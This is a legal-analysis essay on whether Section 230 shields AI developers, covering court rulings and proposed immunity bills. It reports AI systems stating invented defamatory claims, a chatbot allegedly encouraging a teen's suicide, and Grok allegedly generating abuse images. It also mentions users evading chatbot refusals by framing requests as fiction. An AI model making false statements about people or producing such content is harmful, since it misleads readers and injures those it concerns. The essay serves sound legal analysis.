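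Three lawyers at the firm, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, think Seeborg should have treated the AI tool as neutral, since its output depends on what users enter and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. Their argument is good where the tool only restates the advertiser's claim. The promise of 10 per cent a week was fraudulent before the tool processed it, and livelier wording would not have made it more so. But the "proven system" was a further false claim that the journalist had not supplied.

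Seeborg's reasoning about the fraud claim is more troubling. He held that a jury could infer from Meta's review of the adverts that it knew they were fraudulent, even though software did much of the reviewing. In a blog post, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects that this penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. This reasoning recreates the moderator's dilemma of 1995 for any service that has lost the immunity.

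Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June, because a federal securities statute bars suits like this one, in which investors sue under state law over false statements that led them to buy shares. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their suit under the securities statute. They could still sue under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead.

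### New words and old claims

In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman draws a cautious rule from *Bouck* that is a considerable concession for him. He writes that, on one reading, Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model produces but may cover text that it repeats verbatim from its index or from the user.

The rule is simple, but it does not quite match the material contribution test. If a chatbot accurately summarises a libellous article, the wording is new but the libel comes from the article. Section 230 lists software that can "analyze, or digest content" among the services it covers, which gives companies an argument for protecting faithful summaries. But a company would have to show that its summary was faithful, which is a question of fact that judges can seldom settle on a motion to dismiss. The company might keep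 its immunity in the end but lose the early dismissal that makes the immunity valuable.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Google over AI-generated summaries that did not match their sources. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with its search results, had described a Munich publisher as known for "dubious business practices" and linked it and a related publisher to companies that ran subscription scams. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that examined the judgment, none of the cited pages made that connection, and the first did not mention the publishers. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements and banned Google from repeating most of them, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

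The Munich court rejected the analogies Miers had relied on in 2023. German courts had given search results and autocomplete limited protection, but the Munich court said that an overview has its own wording and structure and offers an answer instead of a link or a suggested query. It also shared Volokh's concern. The publishers could not sue the source websites, which had never made the claims, so treating Google as a mere search engine would have left them without an adequate remedy.

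Google had argued that users could check the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it. Google told The Decoder that the overviews are designed to reflect what is already on the web and that the decision is not final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Germany's highest civil court will soon consider a related case from Hamm, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026).

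The Munich ruling doesn't bind American courts, which start from different law. A German search engine is already liable if someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it does nothing, whereas *Zeran* lets an American website ignore the notice. An American judge who treated an AI answer as someone else's content would therefore leave the victim worse off than a German judge who did the same. The Munich court also gave weight to the fact that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, which is irrelevant under Section 230's definitions.

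### The missing appeals ruling

No American appeals court appears to have decided by December 2026 whether Section 230 covers AI output. In August, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the use of the statute for such features "an issue of first impression", meaning no precedent controls it. Even the distinction between writing content and spreading it is not settled nationally. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child, so a judge there might have decided *Suddeth* differently.

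There are few rulings partly because AI companies have avoided the question. When ChatGPT falsely connected a radio host with embezzlement, OpenAI defended itself under ordinary libel law and won. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad precedent on Section 230 when it could win without raising it. As of October 2025, Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 either, in a suit over a teenager's suicide. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defence would probably fail. This is weak evidence, since a company might also hold back a defence it thought had an even chance.

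Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identifies the case as a possible test of Section 230. The users who asked for the images are obvious defendants, so Volokh's worry about a victim with nobody to sue is less pressing here. The court would have to decide whether xAI contributed materially to what makes the images unlawful. If Grok made them, as alleged, that is a strong argument that xAI did.

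Even a clear trial ruling could take years to reach an appeals court. On 10 August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused it Section 230's protection. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) wrote for the panel in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 is "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (quoted in MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). The case was not about AI output, but the reasoning applies to any online service. In the circuit that includes Silicon Valley, a company that loses on Section 230 at the start must now usually defend the rest of the case before it can appeal. Many companies would rather settle, and a settlement sets no precedent.

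## Should AI developers get an immunity of their own?

If Section 230 does not cover most of what a chatbot writes, AI companies need a new statute to get the protection that websites have. Goldman and Miers each favour a different one. Their opponents want Congress to rule immunity out, and both sides argue from the history of Section 230.

### Two proposals for immunity

In his 2024 lecture, Goldman said that an immunity like Section 230 would delay the wave of regulation and "preserve industry dynamism longer". He thinks legal costs hurt newcomers most, so an immunity would keep the industry open to them. But he dismissed its passage as a fantasy and did not say what it would cover.

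To get the protection websites have, an AI company would need immunity for text its own model had written. Volokh warned that someone harmed by that text might then have nobody to sue. The partial answer in Goldman's lecture is to make users responsible for checking what a model tells them. That is reasonable when a user asks for a draft and publishes it unread. But it does not help a builder who loses a job because a customer asked a chatbot about the firm, read about a fraud conviction that never happened, and hired someone else. The customer has published nothing, so the AI company is the only party the builder could have a claim against.

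Miers favors a narrower immunity. After concluding that the existing statute does not cover chatbots, she told Reason that the law will eventually need a new kind of immunity for generative AI and "its mixed authorship dynamics", since the developer and the user both shape an answer. She finds it hard to justify liability where a company has "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them". Suppose a chatbot refuses to call a named builder a fraud, but a user gets the accusation anyway by pretending to write a novel. Miers would not hold the developer liable, but the builder could still sue the user.

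Her proposal would treat victims better than a copy of Section 230 would, but it would help companies less. Courts already consider whether a company took reasonable care when they apply negligence law, so a developer with good safeguards might win without any immunity. A statute would mainly add a way to get the lawsuit dismissed early, but a judge can seldom decide on a motion to dismiss whether safeguards were reasonable.

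Congress could make that decision easier by stating in advance what a developer has to do. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced such a bill, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over a model's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the model to serve a client, provided the developer has published technical documentation about it. The professional would still be responsible to the client, so the victim would still have someone to sue.

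### The opposite lesson from Section 230

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *Learning From Section 230* that Congress should not give AI developers such immunity. The Institute for Family Studies published this Senate testimony in March 2026. Carson points out that when Congress gave the internet industry immunity in 1996, only 16 per cent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. The immunity proved nearly impossible to take back once the industry had grown. Because judges kept dismissing cases, they never worked out ordinary rules for what platforms owe the people they harm. States could not experiment either, because federal law overrode theirs.

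Dylan Moses draws a similar lesson in a 2025 chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law*, where one heading calls Section 230 "A Cautionary Tale". According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Section 230*, a short notice about the chapter, Moses argues that we must not repeat the mistakes of the earlier internet era.

Carson and Goldman both argue from the premise that lawmakers cannot foresee what a young technology will become. Goldman concludes that lawmakers should not restrict it yet, while Carson concludes that they should not protect it yet. But the premise supports caution about any rule that is hard to reverse, whether it restricts or protects. Carson is right that Section 230 has been hard to reverse, since the 2018 exception for sex trafficking cases is the only major cut Congress has made to it in thirty years. Congress could, however, give an AI immunity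 an expiry date. Although the companies would have more money for lobbying by then, they would have to win a new vote to keep the immunity.

Carson also counts federal bills as a form of immunity if they override state AI laws without replacing them. That description fits a bill that overrides state liability law, but not one like the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state rules only in a few listed areas and leave people free to sue.

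He does not oppose all protection. His alternatives include compulsory liability insurance and legal safe harbours for companies that pass an outside review. The second is close to what Miers wants, except that an auditor would judge the safeguards instead of a court. Public Knowledge, which thinks companies should pay for the harm they cause, also accepts that narrow shields are sometimes justified. So the disagreement is over broad immunity with no conditions, which only Goldman among these writers would welcome.

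### The bill to deny immunity

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. Hawley said Congress must not make "the same mistakes" with generative AI as with Big Tech, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), would remove the immunity from any claim or charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the online service. In those cases, the service would keep only its protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

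Hawley told the Senate that the bill would make these companies "liable like any other company", according to his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). This is a fair description for a company that sells a chatbot, but the word "use" also covers websites. If a forum screens posts with a language model and the model misses a libel, the victim could argue that the forum's conduct involved the use of generative AI, even though a user wrote the libel. The forum would keep its protection for the posts it took down but might lose it for the ones it left up. A forum that screened nothing would be safe, so screening could increase a forum's legal risk, as it did for Prodigy in 1995.

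Civil liberties groups and industry groups opposed the bill together. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the groups that warned in a letter that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. Reason later objected that a blanket ban would scare off small companies in cases where the developer might not be at fault.

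In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. The tracking service BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to a committee on the same day, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would impose liability more directly by classifying AI systems as products and letting people sue developers in federal court over defective designs.

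### Which rule is the exception

Under the test Goldman proposed in 2009, supporters of a special rule should explain how the technology is different and why the difference justifies the rule. Applying the test requires first deciding which rule is special. An AI company gets special treatment compared with a newspaper if it has immunity, and compared with a website if it doesn't. Hawley made the first comparison when he spoke of "any other company", and Miers made the second in 2023 when she wrote that generative AI did not demand exceptional treatment.

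*Domain Name Exceptionalism?* (2007), a post on the law blog The Laboratorium, had already accused Goldman of exploiting this ambiguity. It said that he compared each proposed law with a hands-off attitude to the internet in general, which let him call any law he disliked "exceptionalism". The 2009 essay openly states its baseline for each rule, but the same criticism applies, since the choice of baseline determines which side has to justify its position.

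Comparing activities makes more sense than comparing industries. A company whose model composes a sentence is doing what a newspaper's staff do, while a company whose site displays a picture that a user made elsewhere with AI is hosting user content, as other websites do. Carson agrees that Section 230 may still protect the second company. By this comparison, immunity for a model's own words is a special rule, and its supporters have to justify it.

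Goldman's argument that immunity would keep the industry dynamic is weak because it applies equally to any young industry. A better argument is that nobody can check a chatbot's answers in advance, while a newspaper can check its articles before printing them. But this only justifies excusing the company from checking beforehand, not letting it ignore a victim who complains. It therefore supports something like a bookshop's liability, which begins when the seller knows of the libel. The court in *Zeran* rejected that rule for websites partly because a service that risks liability after every complaint will delete lawful posts as well. Chatbots might similarly refuse to discuss anyone who had complained, but that would be a less serious loss because it would not silence any user.

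The case for Miers's immunity is stronger on both steps. Joint authorship distinguishes a chatbot from a newspaper, and a user's deliberate evasion is a good reason to blame the user instead of the developer. Opponents don't need to justify their position if they only withhold immunity for what a model writes. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also expose websites to liability for what their users write, which does need a justification, and "liable like any other company" isn't one.

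In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that special rules for new technologies entrench incumbents and displace long-standing legal principles. He is mainly concerned with laws that burden technology, but his reasoning also counts against a special immunity, which would displace libel and negligence law. If those bodies of law can deal with AI without doing too much harm, Congress has little reason to pass a statute that either burdens AI developers or immunizes them.

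### Whether ordinary law stops weak suits

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best evidence so far that ordinary law can handle generative AI. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied, falsely, that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The journalist soon found that this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for libel in a Georgia state court in June 2023, and in January 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

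The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, for three reasons drawn from existing libel law. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no harm for which he could recover money.

But the case lasted almost two years, even though the only known reader of the statement did not believe it. OpenAI could easily afford the litigation, while a startup with five employees might have paid Walters to drop the suit. An immunity might have ended it at the first motion. The ruling also gives companies less protection than it may seem to, because they could not rely on its first and third reasons if a customer believed a false answer and acted on it.

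In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, by contrast, a federal judge in Florida let most of the plaintiff's claims go ahead in May 2025. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. A teenage boy killed himself after allegedly becoming addicted to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones* and taking its replies as encouragement to do so. His mother sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it.

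In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the decision "extremely dangerous" for the whole AI industry. He objects to the judge's statement that she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. He says words strung together are speech by definition, and the only open question is who is speaking. He is right, though he notes that the defendants had encouraged the confusion. They relied on users' right to receive information, which let them avoid saying whether they were the publishers. Convincing the judge that the output was speech would not have made them immune, since libel in a newspaper is also speech, and newspapers can be sued for it.

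His second objection is to product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The judge allowed these claims where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. Goldman thinks product liability should apply only to physical goods. He also thinks the judge's distinction fails, because an app's design is part of its expression and nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app says. This argument is persuasive for the complaint that the characters insisted they were real people, since that "defect" consists of words. It is much less persuasive for age checks, which an app can carry out before its chatbot has said anything. Goldman argued that a lack of age checks cannot be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them.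 A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to verify their visitors' ages.

The judge accepted that Google might be liable as a component maker because Character.AI had allegedly built its service on Google's model. Goldman's most important objection is that if suppliers are liable for whatever other firms do with their models, they may stop supplying those models and sell only their own products. Startups that depend on someone else's model would then disappear. This is a more specific account of how liability could close the industry to newcomers than anything in his 2024 lecture.

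The case for accountability is that an immunity strong enough to stop every weak suit at the start would also stop some that could succeed. *Garcia* was not obviously weak, and a broad immunity would have ended it before anyone could examine what the companies knew about the danger to children. Claims about design can also persuade a jury. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports that in March 2026 California jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that harmed a child's mental health.

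The parties in *Garcia* later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. In October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. Futurism reported the news that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* and noted that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Companies fail for many reasons, and Google had already hired away Character.AI's key engineers, so the bankruptcy does not by itself confirm Goldman's prediction of ruin.

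*Walters* and *Garcia* cannot show whether AI developers in general can afford to defend themselves under ordinary law. The defendants in both cases had expensive lawyers, and the argument for immunity depends on what happens to firms without such lawyers. Figures on how often small developers are sued, and what they spend before winning or settling, would be far better evidence.

### What Section 230 is worth now

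Supporters of an AI immunity want it mainly because Section 230 ends lawsuits early. Two rulings in 2026 made Section 230 less effective at this. In one, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit denied Meta an immediate appeal because Section 230 is only a defence to liability.

Meta had relied on a sentence providing that "no cause of action may be brought", and no liability imposed, under state laws that conflict with Section 230. Meta argued that if the second phrase protects a company from liability, the first must protect it from the lawsuit itself. The judges replied that Congress might have repeated itself to be safe, or might have meant the first phrase to cover suits that seek a court order instead of money. They added that Congress knows how to grant protection from suit, as in an antitrust statute that expressly gives defendants a right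 "not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal is the whole point of the law. It notes that Roommates.com lost the immunity for its menus, then spent four more years in court before it won. It also cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230 and says that Congress deliberately added the disputed sentence to block litigation. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that small services may delete lawful posts to avoid years of legal bills. EFF notes that the full Ninth Circuit said in the Roommates.com case that the statute protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles".

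The critics have a reasonable argument about the text, but Techdirt's headline goes too far. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start, and a company that loses can ask for permission to appeal early. Meta asked once in this litigation, and the judge refused. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026) reports that in April the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims over Facebook's recommendations and the Myanmar genocide. But companies in the western states have lost the automatic appeal, which matters most where trial judges are unsure of the law, as they usually are with AI.

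Four months earlier, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court read the disputed sentence the opposite way in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The judges held that each phrase must add something, so Section 230 protects companies from being sued and Meta could appeal at once. Meta lost the appeal because the judges also held that the protection covers less than Meta had claimed.

Massachusetts had accused Meta of lying about Instagram's safety and of designing the app to keep children hooked, with an endless feed, autoplaying videos and notifications timed to be unpredictable. The judges looked to libel law, where a publisher is liable for the content of what it publishes. They concluded that Section 230 blocks a claim only if the harm comes from the content of other people's posts. An endless feed allegedly hooks children whatever the posts are about, and the statements about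 safety were Meta's own.

Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, replies that choosing what to publish and choosing how to present it are a single decision. He compares this to a newspaper, which exercises the same judgement when it runs a story as when it puts the story on the front page. He expects plaintiffs to redescribe every complaint about a post as a complaint about the design that promoted it. The comparison is sound but doesn't answer the judges' point about the source of the harm. Their test should also catch the disguised complaints Goldman fears, because a plaintiff who objects that Instagram promoted one harmful post over others is still objecting to what the post says, though trial judges may not apply the test that strictly.

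The privacy group EPIC supported the plaintiffs in both cases. In *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026), it welcomes the Massachusetts decision as a step towards holding technology companies accountable when they knowingly or recklessly harm users for profit. But the decision also weakens part of Carson's argument, since it shows that courts can narrow an old immunity when Congress will not, although this does little for people who lost their cases in the previous thirty years.

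An AI immunity copied from Section 230 would have both problems. Congress could solve the first by stating that developers are immune from suit. The second is harder to solve, because the claims in *Garcia* concerned the app's design as well as the chatbot's replies. An immunity that covered only a model's words would let the design claims go ahead, while one that also covered design would give AI companies more protection than Instagram has in Massachusetts.
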